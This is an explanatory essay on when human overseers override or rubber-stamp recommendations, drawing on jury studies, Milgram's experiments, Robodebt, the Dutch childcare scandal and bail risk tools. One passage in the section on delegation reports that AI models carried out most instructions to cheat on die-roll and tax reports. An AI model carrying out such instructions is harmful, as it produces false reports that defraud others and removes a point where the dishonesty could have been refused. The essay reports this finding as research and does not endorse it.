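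MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, pooled earlier mock-jury research and found the asymmetry across various experiments. They then tested four-person groups that began split two to two. The asymmetry was about as large among members of the public as among students. It appeared when the groups had to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side had the better evidence.

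The law's preference for wrongful acquittals over wrongful convictions seems to give jurors who favour acquittal an advantage, because they only have to show that a doubt is reasonable, while their opponents have to remove it. People who worked alone and wrote down arguments for each verdict did not become more lenient, so the effect seems to require discussion.

Studies of real juries have often not found the asymmetry. In a sample of 367 trials, Waters and Hans looked at juries in which a large majority agreed on the first vote. Those that favored conviction convicted 89% of the time, and those that favored acquittal acquitted 87% of the time. They cite Devine and colleagues (2004), who also did not find the asymmetry in real juries.

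Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that field studies had coded their data in a way that tended to hide leniency. They corrected for this in the data from three of the studies and found an asymmetry, though smaller than in mock trials. They think it was smaller because real trials usually have more one-sided evidence than the cases experimenters choose. They add that if juries showed no asymmetry, that would raise the question of whether jurors were applying the reasonable doubt standard.

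One-sided evidence could also distort the comparison between 89% and 87%, because a "large majority" can be anything from 8–4 to 11–1. In the example above, juries that begin 8–4 reach the majority's verdict 80% of the time if it favours conviction and 84% if it favours acquittal. Suppose the figures for juries that begin 11–1 are 95% and 98%. If 60% of the majorities for conviction are 11–1 and the rest are 8–4, they succeed 89% of the time. If only 20% of the majorities for acquittal are 11–1 and the rest are 8–4, they succeed 87% of the time. These figures are invented, but they match the observed rates even though majorities for acquittal succeed more often at both sizes.

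Even if the asymmetry is real, it is unlikely to help the 15p carer. Her caseworker decides alone, so nobody can raise a doubt that he has to answer. British benefit decisions also generally use the balance of probabilities as the standard of proof, and the mock juries showed no asymmetry under a similar standard.

### Alabama's judges and the choice between life and death

People who can override a decision do not always use that power to show mercy. Until 2017, Alabama jurors who convicted someone of capital murder then voted for either death or life imprisonment without parole, and the trial judge could override either choice.

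Judges nearly always used this power to impose death sentences. *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011), a report by the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that campaigned against the practice, counts 98 overrides from life to death since 1976 and nine from death to life. In a 2013 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave similar figures of 95 and nine since the state adopted the law then in force in the early 1980s (KPBS, 2013). Judges had made 112 overrides by the time Alabama abolished the practice, and according to the Death Penalty Information Center, 91% of these imposed death.

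The counts do not show how often judges rejected each kind of verdict, because that depends on how many of each they received. The Equal Justice Initiative says one county's 27 death sentences made up 6% of the state's total, which implies about 450 statewide. If 98 of those overrode life verdicts, judges accepted roughly 350 death verdicts and rejected nine, or about one in 40. The report does not give the number of life verdicts that judges accepted.

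Some of these judges may have believed that a life sentence was unjustly lenient, in which case their overrides were refusals too. Others seem to have had different reasons. Judge Dale Segrest overrode a jury's vote for a life sentence for Bobby Waldrop, a white 19-year-old who had killed his grandparents, because he wanted his record to look even-handed. He explained in court that otherwise he would have sentenced three Black people to death and no white people.

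Florida and Delaware also allowed overrides. Delaware judges used them mainly to spare people. Only one had imposed death against a jury's recommendation, and that defendant eventually received a life sentence. Florida judges overrode juries in both directions, but by 2011 they had changed death to life in 87 cases and had not imposed death by override since 1999. Sotomayor dissented when the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Mario Woodward, whose Alabama jury had voted eight to four against death. She concluded that Alabama's judges, who were chosen in partisan elections, had apparently given in to electoral pressure. But Alabama judges also had to do no more than consider the jury's view, while Florida judges could impose death against the jury's wishes only if virtually no reasonable person could disagree. With only three states to compare, it is hard to separate the effect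 of elections from the effect of the rules.

Evidence on the timing of elections would help, but the best-known figures are weak. The Equal Justice Initiative reports that overrides accounted for 30% of new death sentences in 2008, an election year, and 7% in 1997, when there was no election. These are two selected years, and Alabama imposed only about 13 death sentences in an average year, so the difference may amount to about three cases. According to the same report, overrides made up half of death sentences in both 1990 and 1991, though only 1990 was a general election year. Judges also served six-year terms, so they were not all up for election in the same year.

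The Week's *Study* repeats a claim by Alabama's association of criminal defence lawyers that 80% of overrides came in the year before the judge's re-election. If elections made no difference, about one in six would fall in that year. But the article first gives the number of overrides that imposed death as 101 and later as 111, which makes the claim hard to rely on. A better test would compare how often each judge rejected life verdicts near an election and at other times.

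### A score without its consequence

None of these studies involved an automated recommendation, so their relevance to overseers is an inference. The Old Bailey's jurors knew roughly what would happen to the people they convicted, and their verdicts changed when the punishments changed. A reviewer who sees a fraud score but not the consequences of confirming it lacks the information that influenced those jurors. He may approve a £2,000 debt that he would have refused if he had known the amount, or that the claimant was only £5 over the limit.

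Showing reviewers the consequence might make little difference in routine cases, since Freedman and colleagues' mock jurors did not respond to penalties within the usual range. It might also lead to unequal treatment, as it did when London juries were more willing to spare women than men from hanging. A reviewer who expects blame for leniency but not for harshness may confirm the severe outcome anyway. For example, an official who overrides a risk score may worry more about releasing someone who then commits a crime than about detaining someone who would not have.

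## Whether employees act on their objections

A caseworker can notice that a claimant owes £2,000 for earning £5 too much, think the debt unjust and confirm it anyway. He may feel that he has to obey, or that the decision is someone else's. He may also worry about his career, or expect his manager to blame him if he cancels the debt and turns out to be wrong. Psychologists have studied the first two reasons in experiments. The evidence about blame and careers comes mostly from accidents and official inquiries.

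### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning at Yale University. An experimenter told each volunteer, acting as a teacher, to give a "learner" electric shocks for wrong answers, rising in steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

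Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most of them with 40 volunteers and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the results together, including several that textbooks seldom mention. These are the most relevant to employees:

| Change from the baseline | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| None | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
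| The volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two other teachers urged the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The experimenter left the volunteer to continue alone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
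| The volunteer chose the level of the shocks | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two versions that differed only in the actors produced 26 and 20 obedient volunteers. The gap between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 25 to 4 when other teachers refused is too large for chance to explain easily.

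People obeyed less when they were closer to the learner they were hurting. Hearing him cry out made almost no difference to the number who obeyed, which was 26 of 40 when he never cried out. If this carries over to offices, a caseworker might be less likely to refuse after a phone call from the carer than after a face-to-face meeting.

Colleagues who refused had a much larger effect than colleagues who urged obedience. A caseworker who works alone may never see anyone refuse, even if several people in the building do. Disagreement between the people in charge also made refusal more common, so an employee may find it easier to refuse if he knows the department's lawyers have doubts about a rule.

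In Milgram's obedience experiments, hardly anyone gave the strongest shock when volunteers could choose the level themselves. Most of the volunteers who obeyed in the baseline version would presumably never have chosen 450 volts. A caseworker might likewise confirm a £2,000 debt that he would not have proposed.

Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter left the room. Caseworkers may also find it easier to disobey when unwatched, and a manager rarely watches each decision they make. But the manager can read the file later, a check that Milgram's experimenter didn't have after leaving the room.

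### Obedience or belief in the project

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*) argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile, not because they were simply obeying. With a colleague, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly volunteers in 15 of the versions would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience tended to be higher in the versions where the raters expected people to identify with the experimenter. But the raters were guessing, and the psychologists among them probably knew some of Milgram's results.

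If Reicher and Haslam are right, some volunteers did not act against their own judgement. A caseworker who is committed to protecting public money could also decide that the carer's debt is harsh but necessary, just as some of the European hiring and banking professionals put their company's interests before fairness. Encouraging him to stand up to his manager would not change his decision, because he agrees with her.

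Haslam and colleagues found that, across 21 of the versions, the experimenter's behaviour and the volunteer's relationship with the learner predicted obedience about equally well, so the experimenter's influence alone doesn't fully explain the results. They also note that many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that in recordings the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed. The 63% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt someone on request.

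Recent studies mostly avoid the higher voltages for ethical reasons. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, stopped at 150 volts. In their standard version, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches. This rate can't be compared with Milgram's 63%, because his volunteers had another 300 volts in which to refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski also expected people to obey less if they had first taught the learner the material instead of only testing him, and the results partly supported this. Similarly, a caseworker who had helped a carer fill in her claim might find it harder to charge her.

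*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method without deception, in which participants give another person real shocks and know they are real. This makes it easier to study refusal among people who believe they are causing harm.

### Passing on the responsibility

The highest rate of obedience in the table, 93%, came from volunteers who read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch. They were helping with the same experiment but could tell themselves that the other teacher was doing the harm.

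Automated decisions offer many people a similar excuse. An analyst sets the system to find overpayments, the software picks out a carer, a caseworker confirms the debt, and staff in another office collect it. Each employee can regard someone else as the person who decided. The caseworker has the weakest excuse because he has the authority to stop the debt, but he may see his work as checking figures rather than charging people.

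Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who give a machine its instructions. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned more if they reported higher numbers than they saw. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others handed the reporting over to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

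| How participants instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Saying which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions made cheating easier because people never had to spell out the lie. The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, since the researchers counted every setting except full accuracy as cheating, and some people may have chosen a middle setting without much thought. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the size of the numbers reported.

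Reviewing a decision differs from delegating one. Someone who sets the dial starts the cheating, profits from it and does not have to look at any particular false report. A reviewer sees a specific outcome proposed by someone else's system and usually gains nothing from it directly. Setting the dial is more like what a manager does when she tells a supplier to build a system that recovers more money, and can sincerely say that she never asked anyone to charge a carer £2,000 for earning £5 too much.

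In the same research, some people had a role more like a reviewer's. They received instructions written by other participants and earned a bonus for following them. In the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four AI models complied with about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The newest of those models dates from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

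Most people refused when asked directly to do something dishonest, but refusing cost them only pennies, and they had no employer and no continuing relationship with the person who gave the instruction. They also knew that a false report was a lie, while a caseworker who confirms the carer's debt is applying a lawful rule. Still, the result suggests that when software replaces employees who carry out instructions, an organisation may lose some people who would have refused the worst ones.

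Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegate in a game where players contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The effect may depend on whether delegating lets a person avoid admitting to something selfish, as the dial did, or helps a group commit to a fair plan.

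### Who gets the blame

An employee who overrides a system may worry that he alone will be blamed if he is wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure even when he had little control over the automated system. The title compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

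One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and their other readings suggested there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. This made the accident much worse.

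Elish argues that the operators made bad decisions because the control room gave them bad information. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters and cut corners on testing. But newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission that criticised the plant's management wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding an automatic system, but people can also blame an operator for failing to override one. When Elish wrote, the safety driver in the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg faced a possible manslaughter charge because she had not taken over in time. Since an employee may be blamed whether he follows the recommendation or overrides it, the moral crumple zone doesn't in itself give him a reason to follow it.

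In a benefits office, overriding the system is probably riskier for an employee than confirming its decision. An override stands out among hundreds of confirmations and usually needs a written reason. If the employee wrongly cancels a debt, an auditor can find their name beside the decision, but the department may never learn of a wrongly confirmed debt unless the claimant appeals. The employee can then say that the system proposed the debt and that colleagues would have confirmed it too.

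The formula for a juror who wants to minimise harm also works for an employee who wants to minimise blame. If a wrong override would bring him four times as much blame as a wrong confirmation, he should override only when he is more than 80% sure that the outcome is unjust. An employee who is 75% sure that a debt is unjust will therefore confirm it, although he thinks it three times as likely to be unjust as just. A safety driver has the opposite incentive, since she would face far more blame for hitting a pedestrian than for braking unnecessarily.

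The accidents Elish describes show how blame can fall on an operator, but we cannot infer the ratio for an ordinary office from them. It probably varies with what the public is worried about. After a scandal over wrongful debts, a department may start to ask why its staff confirmed so many of them.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments that the government thought it had overpaid. *Part A of the Australian Public Service Commission's report* on the officials involved dates it from July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme began with a manual programme and later moved online.

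The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by an earlier inquiry, explains how the automated process worked. The process divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared that average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their earnings, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

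Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and spent the second half on benefits. She correctly reported no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging would spread her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging had produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

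Several officials had objected much earlier. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, received legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. A policy official named Kimber drafted an email saying the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that someone later toned this language down. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager, had intentionally misled officials in the policy department while they were preparing the proposal.

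In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that averaging could create debts that people did not owe. According to The Mandarin, she wrote that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times. The Royal Commission later concluded that she was "absolutely correct" and that people like her "were not listened to", the Goulburn Post reports.

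Public criticism had more effect, at least for a while. In January 2017 the Department of Human Services paused the online system to make changes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had also found that a lawyer gave incorrect advice in 2017 after pressure from others. In April 2017 the Ombudsman decided that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed using it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only in November 2019, more than three years after Taylor complained. Its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the process were unlawful.

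Taylor had recognised the problem and complained to the people she was supposed to tell, but she could not make the department stop. None of the steps the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes in the automated process required an official to agree that a particular person owed money. Where the system worked this way, it removed a decision that a frontline employee might have refused to make. If those employees had been braver, they would have complained more, but the debts would have stopped only if someone with authority had acted on the complaints.

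Senior officials did have that authority. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on how far public servants were willing to go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Their willingness could be obedience, but it also fits Reicher and Haslam's account that people go along with a project because they want it to succeed.

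Taylor also had a stronger case than an employee who objects only that a correct debt is unfair. She could point to evidence that people did not owe the money, and the law turned out to support her objection. A caseworker who thought the 15p carer's debt unjust would have neither advantage, and his managers could reasonably tell him to apply the rule.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. Automation had a less direct role than in Robodebt. The authority's benefits office used a computer model to score claims for risk and select some for staff to check, but the scandal grew out of a fraud investigation called CAF 11, which officials ran themselves.

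Even so, the parents could lose their money before anyone had properly reviewed their claims. According to the government's answers to parliament, the benefits office changed its practice in mid-2016 so that it stopped payments only after asking for evidence and establishing that the parent was not entitled to them. Until then, an official who read a parent's documents and refused to go along with the decision would often have been too late to prevent the harm.

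In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a specialist who advised the tax authority's staff on technical questions, wrote a memo about CAF 11. According to a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, she advised the authority to compensate the parents, it did not follow her advice, and the memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020.

The accounting firm PwC later traced the memo's path through the organisation in *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021). The report quotes an internal remark from March 2020 that the benefits office had rejected a proposal to stop CAF 11 three years earlier. The office's director in 2017 said it had already dealt with some of the problems in the memo, including the practice of stopping payments too early. This would explain why the office saw less need to act, but ending that practice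 would not have compensated the people already harmed by it.

It remains unclear how far up responsibility extended. In 2022, members of the Tweede Kamer noted that PwC had left open two important questions about the role of top officials and politicians in the response to the memo.

Palmen, like Taylor, could advise but not decide. Other institutions might not have backed a refusal either. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the results of a further parliamentary inquiry, said that all three branches of the state had been blind, in a political climate that had hardened against fraud. An official who paid the parents anyway would have had to defend the decision to managers, and perhaps judges, who took a strict view of the rules.

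These two cases cannot show how often employees' objections fail. Inquiries investigate disasters, and if a manager had read a memo like Palmen's and corrected the problem within a week, there would have been no inquiry. The records also omit people who objected privately and kept working, so they cannot show how common it was for employees to speak up as Taylor and Palmen did.

### The cost of speaking up

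Employees may keep quiet because they expect managers to punish them, or because they expect managers to do nothing. Robodebt gives some evidence of both. Riotact (2023) reports accounts from anonymous frontline staff who feared repercussions. One said staff were told to "shut up and just do our job". Taylor's managers seem to have ignored rather than punished her, but colleagues who saw this would have had little reason to repeat her complaint.

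Another employee said she left because the work was actively harming clients. Leaving may relieve her conscience, but it costs her a salary and does not protect the next claimant. It can also make later refusals less likely, because if the people who most dislike a policy leave first, the remaining staff will be more willing to apply it and new recruits will have fewer colleagues who refuse.

The penalties for going along with Robodebt came late and fell mainly on senior people. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covers inquiries into 16 people. SBS reports that 12 had breached the code of conduct, and that the report named only two, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers and creating a culture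 that prevented scrutiny of the scheme.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two of the six people it investigated, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

An employee in 2016 could not have predicted any of this. Speaking up might have annoyed her supervisor the same week, while staying silent carried at most a small chance of trouble many years later, when she might have retired. Someone who cared only about her career would have stayed silent even if she was sure the scheme was unlawful.

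### An employee and a juror

Jurors face few of these costs. Their position differs from an employee's in several ways that affect whether a person acts on an objection:

| | Juror | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Usually serves for one trial and then goes home | Depends on the employer for pay and promotion |
| Anonymity | Votes in private and gives no public reasons | Often has to put a name and reasons on file |
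| Liability | Cannot face punishment for a verdict | Can face discipline for departing from the rules |
| Company | Decides with other jurors | Usually decides alone |
| Finality | Can take part in an acquittal that nobody can overturn | May see a manager or later reviewer reverse the decision |

These differences all occur together, so comparing juries with offices cannot show which matters most. Milgram's results suggest that the presence of other people can be very important, since obedience fell from 63% to 10% when two others refused. But other people help an objector only if they share the objection or are at least willing to voice it.

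An agency could give its employees some of a juror's advantages, for example by having them decide in pairs or by hiding their names from the managers who promote them. It would be harder to make their decisions final. A juror's mistaken acquittal frees one defendant, but a caseworker who could cancel any debt without appeal could do so in every file he received, whether out of prejudice or conscience.

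Employees also have an advantage over jurors because they see many cases. They can recognise a fault that would look like bad luck in a single file, and raise it again if the first complaint fails. A juror who thinks a law unjust can protect only the defendant in front of him, whereas Taylor's managers could have protected everyone whose income the department went on to average if they had accepted her objection in 2016.

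## What overrides in courts and public agencies show

Inquiries into scandals such as Robodebt record objections that failed. Court and agency records also cover many thousands of routine decisions, so researchers can use them to measure how often overseers depart from real recommendations, and in which direction. Sometimes researchers can also tell whether the overrides did any good.

### Kentucky's bail judges

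After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Judges often require money bail, and defendants who can't afford it stay in jail. In Kentucky, a court employee phones the judge within a day, describes the case, and reports whether the defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again is rated low, moderate or high. The judge then decides within minutes. The rating comes from a checklist, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, with a maximum score of 24. A score below 6 means low risk, and 14 or more means high risk.

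In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2024) examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, before and after a law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail. After the law took effect, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, so judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. Every override was harsher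 than the recommendation, because the law only recommended leniency.

The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Nobody monitored how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Unlike the caseworkers in the previous section, Kentucky's judges were free to disagree, and they used that freedom mainly to require money bail.

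Judges in Harris County, Texas, disagreed even more often, rejecting the pretrial department's recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. A federal judge found the county's bail decisions arbitrary in practice, and an appeals court agreed that the system violated defendants' right to due process.

### What a recommendation does to blame

Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels before 2011, yet the new law changed their decisions. This suggests that a recommendation does more than inform judges about risk. Albright's explanation is that the law changed the consequences they would face for a mistake.

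In her model, a judge compares two costs. If he releases a defendant who then commits a crime, people will blame him. If he demands money and the defendant can't pay, the county has to keep someone in jail, but nobody can prove that the decision was wrong, because a person in jail has no chance to misbehave. The judge demands money when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > P(jail if he demands money) × cost of jail

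Suppose that half of the defendants required to post bail end up in jail, and that misconduct by someone released without bail would be ten times as bad for the judge as jailing a defendant. He will then require bail from anyone with more than a 5% chance of misconduct. If sharing the blame with the legislature makes misconduct half as bad for him, the threshold rises to 10%. He now releases defendants whose risk is between 5% and 10% without bail, although he thinks them no safer than before.

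Albright reports that judges in New York City have routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also describes a case in Milwaukee in which a man killed six people while out on low bail. The district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Albright also compared defendants just below 14 points, who got the lenient recommendation, with those just above. After the law took effect, the first group was 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. But a gap of 6.1 percentage points existed before the law, partly because judges heard the word "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. She therefore estimates that the recommendation itself raised the likelihood of such release by 7.6 percentage points. That is an increase of almost half, since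 16% of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail. Another version of her abstract gives the increase as 30–40%.

Some judges, though, may not have asked for the risk level until the law required them to consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already hearing it in about 81% of cases before then, which would lower the effect from 7.6 points to 6.2. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored no points on the checklist. Judges should be able to tell that such people are low-risk without a checklist, yet their rate of lenient bail also rose by 14 or 15 points.

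So the recommendation probably had an effect of its own, but the reason for that effect is less certain. Judges may have felt they owed the legislature's wishes some respect, or may not have wanted to give a reason each time they departed from the recommendation. Either would produce the same rise in leniency without any change in blame.

### The same score in different counties

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants.

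Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have received lenient bail less often even if judges had always followed the recommendation. That gap would have been 3.3 points, but with the judges' overrides it was 9.3.

Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the reform in 2018, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. This may have happened in some courtrooms, but Albright's figures suggest that it was not the main cause of the racial difference. When she let the response to the law vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of it arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants changed their habits less, regardless of the defendant's race. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points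 higher than another's increased lenient bail by about 4 points less. Stevenson's study had found a similar pattern across the state.

Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given them less political cover in racially mixed counties. Judges in those counties could also differ in experience, or have seen more of the people they released get into trouble. Whatever the reason, a defendant's treatment depended partly on the county where the police arrested him. A review of individual overrides for prejudice could miss this, because each judge might be treating his own defendants alike.

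### Outcomes that nobody can see

It is harder to find out whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss court or get arrested again. An algorithm might have released a different 800, including 100 of the people the judge kept in jail. Comparing the two would require knowing what those 100 people would have done if released, but they stayed in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

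A simple remedy is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac did this when they simulated sentencing in Virginia, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something the score left out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, the people in jail were more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is.

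Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this to estimate what would happen if an algorithm released everyone whose score fell below a certain cutoff. For example, if judges who release 80% of this group find that 10% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% find that 11% do, the trend suggests about 12% for a judge who released them all. They repeated this for many cutoffs so that they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a judge could otherwise look better just by jailing more people.

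The last step is the weak point, because the trend might change among defendants whom even lenient judges detain. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the trend in other ways and when they set upper and lower limits on what these defendants might have done if released.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there often overrode the recommendations, detaining some low-risk defendants and releasing some high-risk ones. On average, these decisions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with an algorithm that released as many people.

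About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to override by flipping a coin. About 10% beat the algorithm, but that is only about six people, since the sample contained 62 judges according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is enough to show that skilled overriding is possible, but too few to show much about who can do it.

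The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and experience, but the less accurate judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After one of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants.

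That reaction looks more like fear of a repeat than a judgement about justice. But the researchers could not have given a judge credit for a just refusal, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers assessed their decisions by the same standard. If a judge released a father so that he could keep his job and his children could keep their home, even though he was likely to miss court, the researchers would count this as a good decision only if he turned up.

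To check whether judges were pursuing other aims, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge. The results were similar across groups. This makes it unlikely that the judges looked inaccurate only because they were being merciful to one of these groups, such as the young, but the check would not detect mercy towards particular people within every group.

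### A randomised trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that more than 40 American counties use before trial. It adds up points for nine facts about the defendant and the case. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of such a score. The judge saw the PSA's assessment and recommendation in only some of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

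Randomisation largely solves the problem of unseen outcomes when one only wants to know whether the score helped the judge, because nobody has to guess what any particular detained person would have done. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases in each group, judges without the score release 800 people, of whom 120 reoffend. Judges with the score release 820, of whom 130 reoffend. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. The judges with the score must therefore have detained about 10 fewer of these people. They detained 20 fewer people overall, so they also detained about 10 fewer who would not have reoffended.

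In the real trial, judges who saw the PSA overrode it 30% of the time. Yet showing it to them made little difference to their decisions. There was no statistically significant difference between judges who saw the score and those who didn't in how well they detained people who would reoffend and released people who wouldn't. This was also true for men and women, and for different racial groups.

If the judges would have made nearly the same decisions without the PSA, most of the 70% agreement would have occurred anyway. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges rejected the recommendation about half the time but changed many of their decisions because of it.

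Ben-Michael and colleagues later reanalysed the trial, comparing the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations. Following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes, in particular cash bail for more people who did not need it. So at least some of the overrides probably made decisions more lenient. This is nearly the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different courts and tools, and the algorithm Angelova and colleagues studied may have been better than the PSA.

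### Age and race in Virginia's sentences

Bail judges are supposed to consider only risk. Sentencing judges also consider what the offender deserves, so they have more room to accept a prediction but reject the sentence it would support.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Virginia and Kentucky as case studies of how the effects of risk tools depend on the judges who use them. Virginia introduced a tool for felony sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac later found that the scores influenced judges, with higher scores leading to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges often departed from the advice, and they relied on the scores less over time.

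They departed from the tool's advice in both directions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an offender's age, marital status and employment could each predict a more lenient sentence than the tool advised. Black offenders got longer sentences than it advised.

The leniency mainly benefited young people, who often had high risk scores. A risk tool counts youth against an offender because young people reoffend more. Many people also think the young are less to blame for what they do. A judge could therefore accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think it unjust to give him a longer sentence for being 19. Of the overrides in these court studies, this one looks most like a refusal, but judges may have had a more practical worry, for example that prison would make a young offender worse.

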